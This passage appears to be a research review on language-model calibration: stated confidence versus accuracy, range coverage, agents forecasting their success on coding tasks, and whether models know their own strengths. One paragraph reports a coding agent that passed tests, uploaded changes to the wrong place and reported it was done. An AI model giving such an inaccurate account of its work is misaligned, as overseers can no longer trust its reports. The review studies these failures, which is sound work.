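The highest scorer on the trivia questions underestimated itself and the lowest scorer greatly overestimated itself, which suggests that the error depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Michael and colleagues tested this with six sets of questions. Their eleven models were overconfident by 9 points on average, but the results varied widely between sets and between models. The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models.

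| Question set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | −5 | −5 | −2 | −15 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | −14 | −16 | −6 | −22 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | +8 | +8 | +14 | −3 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | +50 | +26 | +1 | −15 |
| Checking supplied answers (HaluEval) | +24 | +44 | +8 | +2 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | +5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

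All four models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, getting more than 90% of them right. In the full group of eleven, only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was overconfident on either set. Overconfidence was most extreme on the logic puzzles, but only in models that did poorly on them. GPT-4o got 36% right and stated 86% confidence, while o3 got 97% right and stated 82%. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed questions that some models had failed to answer in a usable form, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

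Some models don't overrate their answers. OpenAI's o3 was close to calibrated or underconfident on all six sets. Its confidence was still inaccurate on four of them, where it stated between 76% and 83% but got 86% to 98% of answers right. A company that used its stated confidence to decide which answers need human review would review too many.

In the HaluEval test, Michael and colleagues gave models answers they had not written, about half of them false. They told the models that the answers were their own and asked how likely each was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4, which was reasonably well calibrated on ages at death, gave an average probability of 96%, although only 52% of the answers were correct.

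Comparing question sets cannot fully isolate the effect of difficulty, because the sets also differ in subject and format. LifeEval, the test on ages at death, avoids this problem by asking the same kind of question throughout and varying only the person's sex, current age and the permitted margin of error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). For an 80-year-old man, a good guess is almost sure to fall within 20 years of his age at death, but even the best guess will usually be off by more than one year.

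With a margin of one year, the models put their chance of being right at 34.2% on average, when it was actually 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they put it at 80.5%, when it was actually 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues measured the strength of the effect by the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and 1 if confidence does not fall at all. It averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, so it stated about the same confidence whether the margin was one year or twenty.

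Some models may have memorised the American life tables that supply the correct probabilities. Michael and colleagues had another model check for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, about half of o3's, and only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751. Claude Sonnet 3.7's slope was still only 0.18. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers counted only replies with no sign of memorisation.

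The usual explanation, as in Moore and Healy's account of people, is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The limits of the scale also contribute, because a model that gets 97% of questions right can be overconfident by at most 3 points but underconfident by much more.

This makes any single figure for overconfidence hard to interpret. The 9-point average would have been higher with more logic puzzles and lower with more reading questions. Sun and colleagues found gaps of 22 to 59 points on questions designed to be unfamiliar, but the same models might have been underconfident on school science.

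A model's overconfidence also depends on how researchers ask for its confidence. Xu and colleagues found that giving a model a role changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy. They also found that asking for the answer and the confidence in separate prompts significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions, and made confidence more sensitive to difficulty.

### Ranges that are too narrow

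None of these experiments isolates overprecision, because probabilities for single answers mix it with overestimation. Asking a model to forecast a range for its score separates the two. A model can forecast its average score correctly and still be overprecise if its actual scores fall outside its ranges too often.

Most experiments instead ask models to give ranges for quantities in the outside world. If a model puts the world's silver shortage at between 100 and 120 million ounces and the true figure is 150 million, its estimate was too low, but underestimating the shortage doesn't make the model look better. The model was overconfident because its range was too narrow. Over many questions, 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. Researchers call the share of ranges that contain the true value coverage.

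*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. The models did best on small numbers, with most scoring above 80% for true values between 1 and 10 and most below 65% for values over 100,000.

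Coverage alone can reward useless answers, since a range from zero to infinity always contains the truth for a positive quantity. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used an interval score, where lower is better:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance from the range to the truth

Here α is the allowed share of misses, 0.1 for a 90% range, and the distance is zero if the truth is inside. Raising the top of a 90% range by one unit always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 20 if the truth lies well above the range. On average, this lowers the penalty as long as the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being above the range. The same applies at the bottom, so the best strategy is to give an honest 90% range with a 5% chance left on each side. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the score to logarithms because the questions involved numbers of very different sizes.

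The score shows that low coverage can have different causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges, but they contained the truth only 68% of the time because its estimates were often far off. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals but contained the truth only 5.8% to 39.4% of the time. Seven of the eight models did worse than randomly chosen ranges.

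These models were also overprecise, because their ranges did not allow for how wrong their estimates were likely to be. But telling them to be less certain would not fix the underlying problem, which is that they don't know where the answer lies. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated the size of causal effects from data and gave 95% ranges. In 72% of the cases where the range missed the truth, it was centred in roughly the right place but too narrow, so a wider range would have been enough.

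### Whether asking for more certainty widens the range

A model should give a wider range when asked to be 99% sure that the range contains the true answer than when asked to be 90% sure. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using questions from a school science competition that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Across the small commercial models they tested, 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average.

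They suggest that a model behaves as if it saw the range of possible answers through a tunnel. On each attempt it takes into account only a fraction β of the probability it should consider, and treats that fraction as the whole. A range that covers 90% of what it sees then covers 90% of β:

coverage = requested level × β

If β is 0.65, coverage should be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, which is close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved. But the tunnel is an assumption that happens to fit the results, and it was not tested directly.

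GPT-4o-mini's output probabilities were spread over more values than its written ranges included. When Epstein and colleagues had it answer with a single power of ten and built ranges from the probabilities of the possible answers, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%.

Larger and newer models respond better to the requested confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, all three gave wider ranges at higher levels. But the ranges were too narrow, and the share containing the true answer fell further below the requested level as that level rose. Stating a level in the prompt still helped. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true answer 75% of the time when the prompt asked for a 90% range and 68% when it named no level.

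It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), more effort widened the ranges but did not significantly improve coverage. That study's 95% ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

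If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a researcher can widen them after the model gives them. Epstein and colleagues did this with a method called conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range, and found a margin large enough to cover 99% of these cases. When they extended both ends of each new range by that margin, close to 99% of the ranges contained the correct answer. The method requires similar questions with known answers, and the corrected ranges may be too wide to be useful if the model's estimates are poor.

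### Whether newer models are better calibrated

The studies by Sun, Cash and Michael and their colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares some of these models with their successors on the same questions. The table shows each model's accuracy and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy regardless of direction.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error in points |
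|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 6.7 |

The error fell by more than half between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by almost half between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. Some of this could be the hard-easy effect, because the questions were easier for the newer models. But that effect cannot explain why the error halved between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because their accuracy was nearly the same. The figures don't show what Anthropic changed.

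Newer models are not always better, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had by far the largest error in the table, and neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the older GPT-5. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

Progress on ranges has also been uneven. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, but coverage rose only from 74.6% to 75.3% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the interval score got worse. All the models came out before the middle of 2026, so these results don't show whether later ones have closed the remaining gap.

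## How models predict their success on longer tasks

Answering a quiz question takes little computation, so a model's confidence matters mainly afterwards, when someone decides whether to trust the answer. A programming job can take dozens of steps, and a faulty change to a company's software can be expensive, so a forecast of success is most useful before the work starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on such forecasts with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families.

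### Forecasts before the attempt

In the first experiment, the models read 1,140 Python tasks from a collection called BigCodeBench and gave the probability that they would solve each one in one attempt. The prompt told them not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations.

Models that can reason at length might have solved a task in their hidden reasoning before predicting whether they would succeed at it. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off, so their results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to these models as people normally use them.

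Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their predictions separated successes from failures better than chance. More capable Claude models overestimated their success less and had higher AUROCs, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones.

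### Learning from failed contracts

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model gave its probability of success and its decision together. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. After each contract, it saw the result and its total profit. The prompt told it to maximise profit and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

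The tasks came from a pool of 271 that all the models had solved and a pool of 193 that all of them had failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the pools were built, so the researchers replaced any tasks that did not fit these two models. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

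Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had the largest gains, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even by the ninth contract.

The models that earned more had not become much better at predicting which tasks they could do. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all. It earned more by using the information it already had to choose contracts more selectively. For example, Model B from the first section gives a 95% chance of success to tasks it completes and 85% to tasks it fails. If it accepts every contract it rates above 80%, it accepts them all and breaks even. Raising the threshold to 90% earns it the maximum, although its forecasts are as overconfident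 as before.

### Whether the decisions were rational

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' decisions made sense given the probabilities they stated. A rational agent should accept a contract only when its probability of success is above some threshold. The threshold may depend on how much money the agent has, so the researchers grouped contracts by the model's profit so far and found the threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

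A threshold also reveals how much an agent dislikes losing. At the threshold p, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging gives the value of the dollar it could lose relative to the dollar it could gain:

(u(w) − u(w − 1)) / (u(w + 1) − u(w)) = p / (1 − p)

An agent that cares only about expected profit has a threshold of 50% and a ratio of 1, meaning it gives losses and gains equal weight. An agent that accepts contracts only above 80% treats losing a dollar as four times as important as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, which explains why a small drop in stated confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

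Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions based on inflated estimates. Part of their evidence is that the value each model placed on money always rose with the amount. This is a weak test, because the ratio above is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%, so the calculated value must rise. The consistent thresholds are better evidence, although the models wrote each decision right after the probability and may simply have made the decision match it.

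The high thresholds may also reflect models learning to discount their own stated probabilities, rather than a dislike of risk. If a model says 80% for tasks it has an even chance of solving, a threshold of 80% maximises profit. The stated probabilities and decisions alone are not enough to distinguish this from risk aversion.

### Forecasts during the work

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Barkan and colleagues tested ten model configurations on 499 of them, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

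The forecasts mostly did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the estimate after the first tool call.

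The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the difference gradually disappeared. Several of them discriminated much better when asked to reflect on the submitted solution. Models that reasoned at length showed no better calibration or discrimination in their forecasts than the others.

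### Judging a run from the outside

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had separate copies of a model estimate the chance that the copy doing the work would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files.

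Before the work, the judging copy saw the task and could read the project's code but not run or change it. Other judges saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. After the work, a judge saw the task and the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). The table shows the average estimated chance of success at each stage and the AUROC of the estimates. The last estimate in the table comes from judges told to look for bugs.

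| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 25% complete | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% complete | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% complete | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
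| Actual success | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |

After attempting the tasks, all three models gave estimates more than twice their actual success rates. Underestimates were much less common. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, but only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

For all three models, the judges were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts a judge from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a judge gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name would be hard to find. Another judge gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

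However, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks and few successes (22 for Gemini). The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, since the average estimates were too high by 34 to 77 points before and after the work.

The only exception to this overconfidence was Opus 4.5, which was underconfident late in the run. When the work was 75% complete, its judges gave an average 17% chance of success, which was 10 points too low. They were not recognising the runs that would fail, since their estimates fell more in runs that succeeded (by an average of 46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

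### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies' results for Claude models appear to conflict. During tasks, confidence rose in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested but fell sharply in the Opus 4.5 judges that Kaddour and colleagues used. This is probably because the Sonnet models were assessing work they were still doing, while the Opus judges were reading another agent's unfinished work. Kaddour and colleagues also told their judges to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, which may have drawn attention to mistakes that the agent later corrected. They used a different Claude model and harder tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a separate judge.

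The studies also measured progress differently. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward through the remaining steps. Their averages for late steps therefore include many estimates about finished work, whereas the judges at the 75% mark always saw unfinished runs. When the Opus judges saw only the finished patch, their average estimate rose from 17% to 61%. Both studies are consistent with models being too confident about completed work.

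Estimates made during a run may predict success poorly simply because the agent has not yet settled on an approach. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, state their confidence at every step while searching the web or answering expert-level questions. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end.

The agents often abandoned one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 switches. In one run, an agent was looking for a former headmaster who had become an ambassador, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches. It then found a promising candidate and finished with the right answer and 95% confidence. Its earlier confidence figures were for searches it had abandoned.

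Li and colleagues found much better discrimination at the end of a task than Kaddour and colleagues did. This may be because a research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question, while a programming agent must satisfy tests it has not seen. In this setting, restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than interrupting runs when confidence dipped.

### Asking the judge to look for bugs

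Kaddour and colleagues also told models judging finished patches to look for bugs and other ways the patch could fail before estimating its chance of success. In one task, a patch meant to add a new identifier to a book catalogue's search results failed. The ordinary judge had treated it as a plausible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The judge told to look for bugs had identified a later function that would still leave the identifier out and given the patch a 25% chance.

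The bug search lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced the calibration error for all three models. But when a model succeeds only a third of the time and usually predicts success, lowering every estimate by the same amount will improve its calibration without helping anyone decide which patches to accept. The bug search improves discrimination only if it lowers estimates more for bad patches than for good ones.

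For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered the estimates by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so it did not help identify which patches worked. Platt scaling, which adjusts the ordinary estimates using a curve fitted to known outcomes, reduced the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug search. Estimating 35% for every patch would have had an error of zero, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

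The results for the other two models were more promising. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successful patches and 18 for failed ones, and Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. AUROC rose for both, but neither increase was statistically significant. The search also cost more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

### Own patches and other models' patches

Models might overrate finished work because they favour their own output. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's patches as well as their own on 25 tasks.

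| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both preferred GPT's patches, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Kaddour and colleagues describe GPT's result as self-preference, but if both judges favour their own work equally, self-preference accounts for only 2 of the 23 points and a shared preference for GPT's patches accounts for the other 21. GPT's patches may well have been better, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini solved 22%.

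Both judges also gave the other model's patches a much higher chance of success than that model's success rate on the full set would justify, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence in this study. The models overrated finished code whoever wrote it. However, the test used 25 tasks and no patches from Claude, so it could easily have missed a modest self-preference.

### Results for later models

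Several studies have since tested later models on similar tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. They averaged five forecasts for each task and compared the average with the success rate over up to 32 attempts, a much more precise measure than a single attempt. Overestimates are in percentage points.

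| Model | Success on TBLite | Overestimate | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 22% | 41 |

All three models were overconfident, and the weakest was the most overconfident. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

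Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. On TBLite, the training raised its success rate by 13 points but lowered its average forecast by only about 3. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from its higher success rate.

Agents err in the other direction when they predict their speed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to predict how long tasks would take them. The agents mostly overestimated the time, whereas people tend to underestimate it, an error called the planning fallacy. This result does not contradict the others, because an agent can underestimate its speed and still overestimate its chance of success.

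Models still have difficulty judging finished work. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol estimate whether runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 had succeeded. On a set of office tasks with a 39% success rate, its calibration error was 58 points, close to the 61 it would have had if it had always answered 100%. Its AUROC on those tasks was 0.50, no better than chance, and it did little better on two other sets.

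They improved calibration by having a model split each task into separate requirements, estimate the chance that the agent had met each one, and multiply the results. This lowers estimates, since ten requirements at 95% each give an overall chance of only 60%. With Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, the calibration error fell from between 18 and 49 points to between 9 and 13. But its AUROC did not improve consistently and fell on SWE-bench Verified, which means that much of the benefit again came from lowering estimates in general.

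### Why finished work looks better than it is

An agent that can run code usually tests its work before submitting it, and a passing test may make it too confident. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents, including one using Claude Opus 5.5, on software that they had to extend in stages. When an agent's work passed its own last test, it passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. The agents' own tests were also very weak evidence of success. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, work that passed the agent's last test succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for work that failed it.

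In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of agents' failures to fulfil a request came after a clean test run. The tests often check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done. Misleading test results cannot explain the overconfidence of the judges used by Kaddour and colleagues, because those judges could not run any code.

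Some models may have better information about their chances of success than their stated figures show. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that an agent's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, predicted success much more reliably than the text did. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at each step, with rewards based on whether the whole task succeeded. On recorded runs of household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. When the agent trained while performing the household tasks, its calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and its success rate did not drop.

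## Whether a model's self-assessment is about that model

When a model predicts that it can solve a problem, the prediction may be based on information about its own abilities or on an estimate of how hard the problem is for language models in general. The experiments described so far mostly cannot distinguish the two, because an estimate of general difficulty is often enough to predict a model's own success. If most models fail at olympiad geometry, a model that predicts it will fail will usually be right, even if it has no information about its own abilities.

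To predict which questions it will answer better than a rival, a model must know something about its own strengths that does not apply equally to the rival. If a question looks hard and the model lowers its estimate of its own success from 80% to 50%, it should lower its estimate of the rival's success too, so the question's difficulty does little to show which of them will do better.

Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for individuated metacognition in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They use the term for a model's ability to judge how likely it is to answer a particular question correctly, in a way specific to that model and without attempting the question.

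### A shared scale of difficulty

Twenty models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took six tests of 421 to 1,000 questions each, on general knowledge, exam subjects, legal contracts, competition mathematics, olympiad mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model was asked whether it could get it right, and wrote a short explanation followed by a yes or no.

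Moran and Whiting first examined whether the models agreed about which questions they could answer. Ordinary correlations are misleading here because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 90 and the other only to the easiest 30. The correlation between their answers is just 0.22, despite the identical rankings. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem by assuming that each model has a hidden level of confidence in each question and answers yes when that level passes the model's own threshold. It estimates the correlation between the hidden levels, which is 1 in this example.

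Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to look for common scales that could account for these correlations. A single scale accounted for 55% of the variation in hidden confidence on general knowledge and 48% on exam subjects. On both sets of questions, the models differed mainly in their thresholds. The contract questions fit this pattern less well. Two scales accounted for 36% and 31% of the variation, although Moran and Whiting argue that models that nearly always give the same answer inflate the second scale. They treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because the data violated an assumption of the method.

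Models that answered yes more often on one set of questions tended to do so on others too, but they were not reliably more accurate. The Gemini models were consistently the most confident.

Models are not necessarily wrong to share a confidence scale, since they also tend to fail on the same questions. On general knowledge, one scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in which questions the models got right. But the correlation between this performance scale and the confidence scale was only 0.59 across questions, and it fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which the models disagreed substantially in both confidence and results. Some of this fall was to be expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions would lower almost any correlation. Still, the models' shared sense of difficulty was least accurate on the questions that matter most for comparing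 them.

### Whether the more confident model does better

Moran and Whiting's main test compares two models at a time to see whether a model that says it can answer a question does better than one that says it cannot. The table illustrates the test with two hypothetical models, A and B, and four questions. Each difference is A's value minus B's, counting "yes" and "right" as 1.

| Question | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's result | B's result | Confidence difference | Performance difference |
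|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |

Four questions make six pairs of questions. A pair is concordant if the question with the higher confidence difference also has the higher performance difference, and discordant if it has the lower one. Questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are concordant, while 3 and 4 are discordant. Questions 1 and 4 tie on confidence, and 2 and 4 tie on performance. A statistic called Kendall's tau-b combines these counts:

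tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √((pairs − confidence ties) × (pairs − performance ties))

The result is (3 − 1) / √(5 × 5) = 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that the differences in confidence have exactly the same order as the differences in performance, and 0 would mean no relationship.

For the real models, the average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on competition mathematics. These values are very small, though statistically significant.

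Even a high tau-b would not prove self-knowledge. Suppose B says no to all four questions and gets them all wrong, while A says yes to two easy questions, which it gets right, and no to two hard ones, which it gets wrong. Tau-b is then 1, but A only needed to know which questions were hard. To rule this out, Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. The effect disappeared on every set except competition mathematics. Comparing fewer pairs of models means they might have missed a very small effect, but the effect was already very small before the restriction.

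Another check shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping every forecast attached to its result. This preserves how well each model's confidence predicts its own success but removes any agreement between models about which questions are hard. Tau-b was clearly higher on the shuffled data than on the real data, except in competition mathematics. Most of the accuracy in the models' confidence therefore came from information the models shared.

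The test allows only yes-or-no answers. A model that would give itself a 60% chance of solving one problem and a 95% chance of solving another would answer yes to both, so the test misses any self-knowledge reflected in that difference.

### The exception in mathematics

In competition mathematics, confidence still predicted which of two equally accurate models would do better on a problem, but mostly when one was a reasoning model and the other was not. The median tau-b for these mixed pairs was 0.129. The effect was not significant for pairs of reasoning models or pairs of non-reasoning models.

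The models' explanations before answering suggest why. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported that they could. Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a simple program that looked for signs of a worked solution, such as numbered steps and mathematical notation. Barkan and colleagues had turned reasoning off in their programming forecasts to prevent this.

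Moran and Whiting do not count a forecast based on an attempt as self-knowledge, because their definition excludes exercising the ability in question. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model to use, since the forecast is still about the model that made the attempt. But such a forecast takes about as much work as doing the task, and a model can't make one when the task is to beat an opponent whose moves it has not yet seen.

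The reason the effect disappeared between two reasoning models is less clear, since their attempts should sometimes have had different results. Perhaps a model that reaches a wrong answer usually judges that it has solved the problem, so both models answer yes.

### Reports about oneself and about AI in general

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model about itself and then ask the same question about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with nine models in *Strangers to Themselves*, testing three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning. Most of their nine evaluations measured conduct, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, rather than ability. One measured accuracy on exam questions in different subjects.

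The models predicted their own rates for each situation or subject, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The models saw only a description of the situation in some conditions and the exact evaluation questions in others.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation, nine evaluations | Correlation for exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
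| Description, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Averages over other models have an advantage because averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. In a fairer comparison, which matches one model's answers with one model's behaviour, the models' predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models'.

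The exam accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was specific to a model, because the models mostly did badly on the same subjects. Even a model with excellent self-knowledge would have had very little model-specific variation to predict. Moran and Whiting's test is more informative about ability because it uses single questions and concentrates on those where two models differ.

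In preliminary tests, Blandfort and Pawar also had six models, identified by name, predict their own and each other's exam accuracy from descriptions of the subjects. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions about itself correlated at 0.07 with its actual results, while the other five models' predictions about it correlated at 0.29 to 0.50. When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions about another model fit their own results (0.28) better than that model's results (0.21). A model's own ability to answer a question apparently affects its predictions about other models, so its estimate of a rival may partly reflect its own ability.

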